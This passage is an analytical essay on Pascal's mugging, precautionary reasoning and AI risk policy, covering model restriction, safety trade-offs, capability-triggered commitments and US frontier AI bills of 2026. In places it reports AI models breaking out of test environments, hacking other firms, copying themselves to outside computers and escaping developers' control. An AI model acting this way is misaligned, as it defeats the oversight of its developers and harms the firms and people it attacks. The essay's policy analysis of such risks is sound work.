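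In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour gives a version of Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger adds that the local brewery is developing a vaccine, but will have to stop unless somebody buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. If humanity could otherwise have ten quadrillion future lives, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause, the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

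The stranger points out that the same reasoning applies to everything else the man does. Driving to one shop instead of another might cause a crash that kills a diplomat on the way to prevent a nuclear war, and even a tiny chance of that matters far more than the price of groceries. The objection to reasoning from the stakes alone is that it can justify buying a pint, changing shops or, as the stranger remarks, committing murder.

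### A catastrophe on the other side

The *many gods* objection to Pascal's Wager is that some other god might punish people for believing in Pascal's. The philosopher Neil Manson applied it to the *precautionary principle*, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that Manson's target is a version he calls the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. But the precautions might cause a catastrophe too. In one of Manson's examples, cutting greenhouse gas emissions causes a worldwide depression, which brings militarist governments to power, and they start a nuclear war.

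If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough for the principle to apply, it requires us both to cut emissions and not to cut them. Maximin doesn't settle the choice either, because the worst case is the same whether or not we cut them.

The objection defeats the catastrophe principle, but not arguments that compare probabilities. Rendall (2017) makes this point about climate change in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Either cutting or raising emissions might ruin the world, but scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good reason to think that higher concentrations are more dangerous. Nobody has a comparable theory of how wind farms would lead to nuclear war. As long as the loss is finite, the more likely catastrophe should count for more.

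Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that their method would forbid us to drop a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two risks balance out.

Balfour's stranger could reply that, although we can tell an equally silly story about each shop, the stories are unlikely to be *exactly* equally probable, and with trillions of lives at stake the smallest difference outweighs the price of the groceries. This is correct if somebody has a reason to think one story more likely. Usually we have no idea which one is, and then the difference gives us no reason to choose either shop. But people can nearly always find some slight reason to think one story more likely. Rendall considers whether television signals might attract aliens, who seem a little more likely to destroy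 us than to save us, and doesn't dismiss the worry outright. The balancing argument therefore answers most such stories but doesn't completely solve the problem.

### How low to set the bar

Engineers who work on dangerous machines pay attention to unlikely disasters. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) sums up their practice as the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This follows from p* = C / L, since a larger loss L means a lower break-even probability p*.

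The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that a technology that threatens the human species, such as advanced AI, should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Price calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, and Kent would want a far lower limit. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten million risk of killing everyone means 800 expected deaths.

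Price considers the objection that "big bang, low bar" would prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a big enough bang, and calls it reasonable. Price replies first that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. This helps with the stranger in the pub, who has no expertise, but helps less when experts disagree. The second reply is that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection completely if those probabilities are well founded, but someone who rejects them will still want to know why a much smaller probability should worry us.

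The slogan also leaves out C, the cost of responding. Reading a warning takes little time and paying a few experts to check it costs little, so a very low probability should be enough to justify doing either. Shutting down an industry costs much more and needs a correspondingly higher probability. Price mainly criticises journal editors for dismissing the risk from AI without the expertise to judge it, and the slogan supports that complaint much better than it supports any particular ban.

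Another defence is that people routinely, and rightly, act on risks of around one in a million, and hardly anyone calls this falling for Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the failure very rarely causes a fatal crash, but pilots still practise for one and plan for it before each take-off. People vote in elections of millions although a single vote hardly ever decides the result, and governments search for asteroids that will almost certainly miss Earth.

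Pilots' training is a slightly misleading example, because airlines operate about 36 million flights a year. If one in a million crashed, there would be 36 crashes a year, so a crash isn't a remote possibility for the industry as a whole. A collider accident could happen only once. But the search for large asteroids was also preparation for something that would probably never happen in the lifetime of anyone paying for it, and it was good value by the standards of American government programmes.

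The defence does show that we shouldn't ignore every risk below some fixed size. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignored all risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and over 50 years of crossing once a day would have about a one in seven chance of being seriously injured. Whether the risk falls below the cut-off depends on how many crossings we count.

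### Grounded and merely conceivable risks

A small probability is *grounded* when people have evidence for its approximate size that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. For example, people estimate the chance of an engine failure from flight records and the chance of an asteroid impact from telescope surveys. In a close election with 100 million voters, a simple model puts the chance that one vote decides the result at around one in 100 million. That is far below one in a million, but it isn't Pascalian, because it is grounded.

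Pascal has no basis for assigning a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger keeping his promise. He could as easily have said 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, which would have made the expected value of the offer a million happy days or about a quarter of an hour, respectively. When the answer can change that much without any change in the evidence, the calculation can't guide a decision. Szabo's tests for long-shot claims identify the same fault.

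A warning can also be well grounded without a reliable estimate of probability. The *Challenger* engineers had no long record of cold launches, but they had designed the seals and knew how cold affected them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes David Resnik's proposal to take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and *plausible*. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as that it fits what we already know or resembles past cases, even if nobody can say how probable it is.

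It is hard to say how much evidence makes a threat plausible. Turner and Hartzell point out that if almost any hint of harm is enough, every risky activity counts as a threat. If we demand strong evidence, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Requiring a causal mechanism is a useful middle standard, because people can examine its steps one at a time and check whether acting is more dangerous than not acting. For example, a collider might make strangelets, but only when it is switched on.

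Even a good mechanism is no longer a useful guide when the probabilities are small enough. Kent concedes that the collider might contribute to an unforeseen discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. At that level, a merely conceivable benefit can outweigh the danger, and a merely conceivable harm from the same discovery can exceed it. Kent's strictest limits are therefore much harder to apply than the comparison with 120 deaths.

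The strangelet warning was plausible enough to deserve an investigation, and physicists could test its steps against theory and against the survival of the Moon and stars. Kent thinks more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk. Nobody can investigate the motives of our simulators in this way, so Greene's warning about experiments is much closer to the mugger's than to the strangelet warning.

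## AI policy, where the right response depends on how the danger works

A government that fears a collider will make strangelets can prevent this by keeping the collider off. It is harder to know what would protect us from AI, because people who agree that it could cause a catastrophe disagree about how, and a measure that protects us if one account is right can make things worse if another is. Two people who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether a policy would help. In the break-even rule, r (the share of the loss averted) may be positive for one and negative for the other. If r is negative and the policy has no side benefits, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it.

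### Restricting powerful models or spreading them

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on probabilities left open how AI might cause a catastrophe. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) takes up that question. It argues that AI's effects will come slowly, because hospitals, courts and companies need years to reorganise around a new tool, and that people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. The effects could still be enormous, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

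Narayanan and Kapoor consider misuse a more pressing danger than rebellion, and they think the model itself is a poor place to stop misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will go to customers or to the victims of a fraud. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and better-protected software, and they want the defenders to have good AI too. They call the general strategy *resilience*, meaning steps taken now that help society cope with whatever happens later.

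Narayanan and Kapoor reject *nonproliferation*, limiting who can build or hold powerful models. A government might require licences or ban companies from publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also argue that the limits give a few companies a great deal of power and leave everyone dependent on them, so that one flaw can spread to thousands of products.

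The case looks very different to people who expect AI to outperform humans at nearly everything. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Training the system to refuse may not prevent this, because the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly published model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and the police found enough of its sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence the cult lacked. If one user can do that much harm, every extra copy of the model adds to the danger, and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

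Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is to control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence services. This approach amounts to resilience, and Nielsen accepts that it has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for a while with AI. It stops working if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, or if attacking turns out to be much easier than defending. The argument over who may hold a powerful model is therefore largely about how fast AI will improve and how much easier attack is than defence, and both questions are part of the risk claim.

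In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use nuclear technology to make a similar point. Heavy regulation of nuclear power probably cost many lives, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Yet hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Whether a restriction on AI is more like a rule for reactors or a rule for bombs depends on what AI will be able to do. Winter and Bullock observe that people who want to leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it won't become powerful enough to need the kind of rule we have for bombs.

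### Neither policy is best in both worlds

The next table gives invented expected losses, in trillions of dollars, for two policies in two possible worlds. The losses include harm from attacks and accidents, and benefits that people miss out on.

| | AI stays normal | AI becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict powerful models | 3 | 40 |
| Spread them and build defences | 1 | 60 |

Neither policy dominates. If AI stays normal, restriction loses an extra $2 trillion, because defenders have worse tools and a few companies control the market. If AI becomes superhuman, restriction saves $20 trillion by keeping the most dangerous models away from most attackers. Let s be the probability that AI becomes superhuman. Restriction is better if

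20s > 2(1 − s)

which means that s must be above 1 in 11, or about 9%. (Minimax regret favours restriction whatever s is, because the worst mistake costs 2 instead of 20. But that depends on having the superhuman column in the table, which a sceptic may refuse to allow.)

These figures assume that restriction works, which is also in dispute. Winter and Bullock doubt that limits in democracies would lower the long-run risk, since authoritarian states would carry on with the research. If restriction saved only $2 trillion in the superhuman world, s would have to be above 1 in 2 for restriction to be the better policy. If the danger is that a system escapes from the company that built it, keeping models inside a few companies does nothing to prevent that, so the saving may be zero. Spreading the models would then dominate, even for someone certain that superhuman AI is coming. The useful restriction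 for that person would limit what the companies themselves build.

People can also reach Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions from the opposite premise. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that their policy advice may be right because AI *isn't* normal, since a country that slowed its own defences would be exposed to adversaries who kept improving their means of attack. The agreement is limited, though, because the paper also favours keeping the direction of the technology under the control of the United States and its allies, which is hard to combine with publishing the weights of the best models.

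### Estimates that are not low

Many researchers deny that the probability is low. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in a June 2025 interview that he often gives a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping us out, and called it a gut feeling. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Alexander's 2026 estimate is at least one in five. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, mentions an older survey in which 36% of AI researchers agreed at least weakly that AI could cause a disaster this century on the scale of a full nuclear war.

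These are judgements about catastrophe, while s is only the chance that AI becomes superhuman. But if the catastrophe someone fears requires superhuman AI, they must put s at least as high as the chance they give the catastrophe. If Hinton and Amodei have that kind of catastrophe in mind, their figures imply that s is above 1 in 11. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody can justify such figures, and they may be right.

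The estimates undermine the comparison with asteroid defence, because people can support asteroid defence without expecting an impact. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% thinks it is as likely as a coin landing heads twice in a row. Offering that person a policy suited to a remote danger means rejecting their estimate without saying so.

### An argument that safety measures make things worse

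Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI threatens humanity and argue that efforts to make it safer may increase the danger. They start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't save her, so she will break her neck instead of an ankle. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

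1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilised instruments don't become more dangerous.

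The first premise has to be very strong. Suppose that without safety measures AI fails early and kills a million people, and that with them any failure comes later and kills ten million. If the later failure is certain, the measures lead to nine million more deaths. If it has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected toll is 500,000, so the measures save lives on average. They do so whenever that chance is below 10%.

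Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good. Fallible people have to write the rules and build the off switches. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, while great power can do damage even when used at random. And if AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay roughly level, in which case a brief lapse in protection will eventually let a disaster through. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a failure at some point over an unlimited future, but weaker grounds for expecting one this century. If the failure is delayed by several hundred years, a great deal of good can happen first.

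The second premise is weaker near the top of the cliff. Once any fall would be fatal, using more chalk to climb higher doesn't make a fall worse, as Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that AI has no such limit, since a system could do worse than kill everyone. The premise also leaves out measures that limit the damage from a failure. For example, a network that detects new pathogens reduces the harm from an engineered plague, however clever the plague's designer is. Most of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose are of this kind, so the argument counts much less against them than against work on preventing failures.

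The third premise has the biggest gap, because it considers only the first failure. A climber who falls four feet may get up and start again. Likewise, if a small AI disaster wouldn't stop development, withholding safety measures just adds an early disaster to the later one. The argument works only if the small disaster would end AI development or make people more careful, and whether it would is a political question. The premise also treats every safety measure like chalk, which helps a climber get higher before falling. A limit on how powerful AI may become would keep the climber near the ground, so somebody who accepts the argument has a reason to support such a limit.

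Nielsen thinks that much research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities, and that others can easily reuse its methods to build less safe models. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could disagree about this research. Someone who fears a system that escapes control would see it as the obvious thing to fund, while someone who fears what people will do with an obedient system may think it adds to the danger.

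### Building up the means to respond

Winter and Bullock hope to avoid choosing between restriction and freedom. Their strategy, *radical optionality*, is to regulate lightly for now while governments hire experts, gather information about AI and obtain flexible legal powers that they could use if the danger became clear. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a warning against regulating too early. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once.

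They are unusually open about what they assume. They list four premises:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may really arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its risks and benefits.
- A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

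Winter and Bullock say that defending the first premise is beyond the scope of their essay. A reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest, and they concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if progress levelled off. Radical optionality therefore isn't a no-regret policy, though a government's experts would still be of some use in helping it understand software better.

How much the argument relies on the first premise depends on how much the policy costs. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the remaining 5% would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For that, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. A programme costing $1 billion would have to be worth $20 trillion, which a second industrial revolution could conceivably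 be. One costing $100 billion would have to be worth $2,000 trillion, more than three times Posner's minimum figure for human extinction. The argument supports generous spending, but the ratio of benefit to cost must fall as spending rises.

If we take the 5% to assume that transformative AI is coming, we still have to multiply by the chance that it is. If the expected benefit before that adjustment is a thousand times the cost, the $1 billion programme is worth funding as long as the chance is above 1 in 1,000. Many sceptics would put it higher than that, but someone who thinks transformative AI is impossible, or a one in a million prospect, wouldn't.

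Keeping options open also depends on an assumption about how the danger works. If the danger is what strangers could do with a published model, a government that waits loses an option, because it can't unpublish the weights. Winter and Bullock worry about the opposite mistake, acting too soon, because regulations tend to stay in force long after people have learned that they were wrong. New legal powers also create a danger similar to the deflection dilemma, because an official who can halt a dangerous model can also halt one that embarrasses the government. Light regulation with strong reserve powers suits a danger that gives clear warning, but is much less suitable for one that arrives suddenly.

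Winter and Bullock tell people who favour stricter rules to support these measures anyway, because an international ban or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is sensible advice for someone who thinks preparation will help, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who expects light regulation to allow the decisive mistake before governments are prepared.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

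Another way to postpone the argument is to agree in advance on what evidence would change the policy. The policy writer Dean Ball set such a test for himself. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he explains that he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because the models of the time reasoned too poorly to convince him that a catastrophe was near. He publicly promised to change his mind if models' reasoning improved. OpenAI then released o1, which could reflect on its answers and correct mistakes, and after a few weeks of experiments Ball decided that this was the breakthrough he had described. He later supported SB 53, the bill's successor.

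Ball is cautious about regulation because it locks in the assumptions made when it was written. SB 1047 defined the models it covered partly by the computing power used to train them, and Ball says the figure was out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. He prefers "no regrets" measures that would suit a world with transformative AI without assuming that it will come. A reader of the essay points out that waiting is risky too, because Ball himself predicts that the politics of AI will become cruder and more populist, so by the time people know which policies are wise, they may no longer be able to pass them.

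AI companies have made similar commitments on a larger scale. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to withhold a model that passes a set level until they have suitable safeguards. These levels resemble the space agencies' thresholds for asteroids, but they are based on what a model can do rather than on the probability of a disaster. Judging the danger from a model's abilities requires a theory of how they would lead to a disaster.

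A worked example with invented numbers shows where the disagreement returns. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Before the test, a sceptic thinks a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and a worried colleague thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance. The test flags the model. By Bayes' theorem, the sceptic's probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 14%

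and the colleague's becomes 64%. If withholding the model is worth the cost only above 30%, they disagree about what to do, although they watched the same test and trust it equally. A second, independent test that also flags the model would take the sceptic to 72%, and then both would withhold it. Triggers can thus settle an argument that nobody could settle in advance, provided that people agree on how reliable the tests are. But nobody can measure how often a test would catch a model able to escape human control until there are such models to test.

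Mengesha adds that the companies have no trigger for several awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but then fails to improve itself. Rivalry is another difficulty. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This makes sense if the safeguards are meant to stop one company's model from being the most dangerous available, but very little if each additional unsafe model is a separate chance of disaster. Experiments on climate cooperation also suggest that people contribute much less to preventing a disaster when they don't know where the threshold lies, even if they would all prefer to cooperate.

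Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say beforehand what they would do in each of a list of imagined emergencies. They could post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act. A sceptic could easily support this, because the registry covers ordinary cyberattacks as well as runaway AI systems. But somebody still has to decide which emergencies are plausible enough to put on the list.

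### The American bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable AI models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one with a Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

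Their sponsors give different kinds of reasons. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy says that developers should have to show they have done their homework. Neither reason depends on concern about extinction. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writes of an existential threat to humankind and of developers losing control of rogue agents.

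The main provisions also need different premises. The details of FRONTIER's reporting rules and register come from the July version.

| Provision | Bill | What it takes to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of safety incidents | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | Ordinary harms such as hacking |
| Public register of large developers | FRONTIER | Ordinary harms |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | Ordinary harms |
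| Independent checks on developers | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Ordinary harms, for most of it |
| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | A credible large disaster |
| Government approval before any release | MONITOR | A credible large disaster |
| Government tests before internal use | SAFE AI | A model that can do harm before release |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI | Loss of control, or change too fast to manage |

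Someone who regards AI as a normal technology can easily support the first three. Narayanan and Kapoor favour collecting better evidence about AI's failures, and a review in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes. The July version of FRONTIER would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident required no actual harm. Aviation authorities similarly learn from reports of near misses.

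King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed outside organisations would carry out the independent checks, judging whether a very large developer's plans, if it followed them, were adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. Checkers can tell whether a company follows its own plan without a theory of catastrophe, but they need one to decide whether the plan is adequate.

The power to block "catastrophic" AI models is easier to accept when the term covers harms far smaller than extinction. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a draft proposal by the company that sets the threshold at more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A person who dismisses the idea of extinction by AI can still believe that a model might help someone shut down a power grid.

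But a low bar changes what the government needs to know before it acts. Suppose that halting a popular model for a month costs $2 billion. If the threatened damage is $1 billion, the halt isn't worth it even if the damage is certain. If the threat is a pandemic that would cost the United States about $16 trillion, as COVID-19 did, a halt that removed the danger would be worth it at any probability above 1 in 8,000. Officials would have the same legal power in both cases, but they would have to decide which danger they feared each time they used it. The July version of FRONTIER put the burden of justifying an emergency order on the Commerce Secretary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026) and set fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

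MONITOR's approval system is more demanding, because it would delay every advanced model, including the harmless ones. The government already does something like this informally. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration later cleared a wider launch. A country that expects an occasional large cyberattack might prefer to punish careless developers afterwards. Approval in advance makes most sense when the damage would be irreversible.

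The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them even internally. A few years ago, only people who feared loss of control would have asked for this, because a model that no customer can reach seems unable to hurt anyone. The break-outs that Jacobs mentions now give people without that fear a reason to want it too. Provisions can move up the table in this way as incidents accumulate, even if no one has settled whether the catastrophic risk is real.

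The act would also let the government's AI testing centre make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. For someone who expects AI to improve itself beyond anyone's control, this is the most important clause in any of the bills. Cappelen and colleagues' argument, if it holds, also supports the clause, because the clause holds down AI's capabilities. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology would think the clause delays medicines and security tools and protects nobody. A person worried only about jobs might also like slower progress, but would have more reason to regulate how employers use AI than how companies research it.

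Whether the act's timetable is reasonable also depends on whether the risk is real. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. If AI stays a normal technology, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire good evaluators and write careful rules. If companies automate their research before then, the limits on growth may come too late to slow it.

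## How opinions about the remedy affect opinions about the risk

A minister may find an astronomer's warning about an asteroid harder to believe after learning the price of a deflection system, even though the price is not evidence of whether an asteroid is coming. If people's opinions of a risk depend partly on what they think of the remedy, they will struggle to judge the two separately, even where logic allows it.

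### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, suggest that people who deny a problem are often reacting to the remedy they associate with it. In their main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a regulatory policy to deal with the warming, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

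Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports an experiment in which 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as stated when the proposed policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs. But in a similar experiment on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how common break-ins were if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

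The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if 188 people split equally between two parties and two remedies, each group would have only 47, and the 33-point gap among Republicans would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The remedy probably affected Republicans' answers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

It's also unclear how irrational the Republicans were. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares them to a patient whose doctor prescribes a year of gruelling treatment. The patient may ask for a second opinion, although he would have taken a pill without question. This is sensible, because a second opinion is much less trouble than a year of unnecessary treatment. But he would be wrong to decide that he is probably healthy because the treatment sounds awful. The Republicans seem closer to that mistake,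 since they were asked about temperatures, not about how much evidence they wanted before acting. Some of them may instead have suspected that the forecast came from people who wanted a carbon tax, which would be a reason to trust it a little less.

### Later tests

Researchers repeated the design in September 2020 with COVID-19 in place of the climate. They showed 438 Americans a one-minute video that emphasised either government regulation or market competition. Both versions ended with the same forecasts for American deaths by the end of the year, 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they didn't. After the market video, conservatives gave higher estimates of deaths only for the scenario in which people followed the guidelines, and strong supporters of free markets did so only for the scenario in which people didn't. This supports the original finding only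 in part, since a robust effect should have appeared in both scenarios for both groups.

In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025, *Solution spillover*) created a political divide on issues that had not divided the parties by pairing them with liberal or conservative remedies. Some people took the problem less seriously because they disliked the remedy. Others exaggerated the problem because they liked the remedy, an effect they call *solution attraction*. So people who accept a risk also have reason to doubt their own opinions, particularly if they would enjoy living under the remedy. But the experiments measured how important or worrying people found an issue, which can change even if they think a disaster is just as likely as before.

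A much larger experiment on a related idea found no effect. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, recruited 4,000 American adults and assigned about 1,600 of them to a test of beliefs. Half of these could take $20 for themselves from a donation to fight climate change. The others could only divide the $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for an accurate answer.

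About 41% of those who could take the $20 did so, which gave them a motive to believe that the science was shaky. But that group guessed on average that 33 scientists were doubtful, while the other group guessed 36. This difference is the opposite of what that motive would predict, and it could easily be due to chance. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is an increase of less than one supposed doubter per 100 scientists.

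The null result doesn't refute solution aversion, because Stoetzer and Zimmermann tested whether people distort their beliefs to excuse selfishness, while Campbell and Kay tested whether they do it because they dislike a policy. It is still a reason for caution, since participants who can earn money for accuracy have less reason to answer out of party loyalty. Some of the Republicans in Campbell and Kay's 2014 study may have been objecting to carbon taxes rather than reporting what they believed about temperatures.

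Research on climate messages gives little reason to think that advocates could win over many sceptics just by offering a remedy they liked, as they could if solution aversion were as strong as the 2014 figures suggest. McCright (2016) found that presenting climate policy as an economic opportunity barely changed beliefs about climate change, and neither did three other ways of presenting it. A message denying climate change did lower belief, most of all among conservatives. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021), a review of many such experiments, also finds belief easier to weaken than to strengthen. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* concludes that people's views are "quite rigid". In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which tested 11 interventions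 on 51,224 people in 60 countries, the effects on belief did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives. Most of these messages didn't change the remedy, so they are only indirect evidence, but a minister who doubts the risk may well still doubt it when offered a cheaper policy.

The same question arises about politicians. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, a survey in eight countries, finds that politicians' opinions of climate policies are closely associated with whether they think humans cause climate change. It suggests that greater agreement on the science could lead to better debates about policy. That is plausible if politicians oppose the policies because they doubt the science. More evidence will help much less if they doubt the science because they oppose the policies, and it is hard to tell from a survey taken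 at one time which came first.

### Separating assessment from management

Governments have tried to protect estimates of risk from this kind of influence. During disputes over suspected carcinogens such as saccharin and formaldehyde in the late 1970s and early 1980s, critics accused American regulators of adjusting the science to suit rules they had already decided to issue or avoid. Congress asked for advice, and the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, responded in 1983 with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book.

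The Red Book told agencies to distinguish *risk assessment* from *risk management*. Risk assessment means working out whether a substance is harmful, how the harm depends on the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk management means deciding what to do, taking account of costs, the law and politics. An official who dreaded the cost of banning a chemical was not supposed to make it look safer. Some people wanted to move all risk assessment to a separate scientific body, but the council rejected this because assessors have to know what regulators need to find out.

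The council also knew that assessors couldn't rely on data alone. Suppose that 10% of rats develop tumours at 1,000 times the dose that people receive. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, people face a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, they may face none. Researchers would need tens of thousands of rats to see the difference directly, so in practice assessors have to choose an assumption. The Red Book called such choices *risk assessment policy* and recommended that agencies publish general guidelines for them. An agency that had already committed to an assumption could not pick a more convenient one when a particular chemical came up. Similarly, the space agencies set their asteroid thresholds before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4.

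Later reports by the council kept the distinction but changed the order of work. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) advised the Environmental Protection Agency to explain its standard assumptions and say what evidence would justify departing from them. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that the people affected help decide what an assessment should cover, since even an excellent assessment is of little use if it addresses the wrong question. *Science and Decisions* (2009) went further, recommending that agencies identify the possible policies before starting an assessment, while still warning managers not to interfere with the results.

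This is a sensible revision. The minister needs to know how long harvests would fail after an impact if he is considering a food reserve, and how many years of warning astronomers could give him if he is considering a deflection system. The assessors should investigate the questions his proposed remedy raises, and reach their findings regardless of his opinion of it.

### How much evidence is enough

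The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even careful scientists can't keep values out of their findings. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but the evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how strong the evidence must be. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

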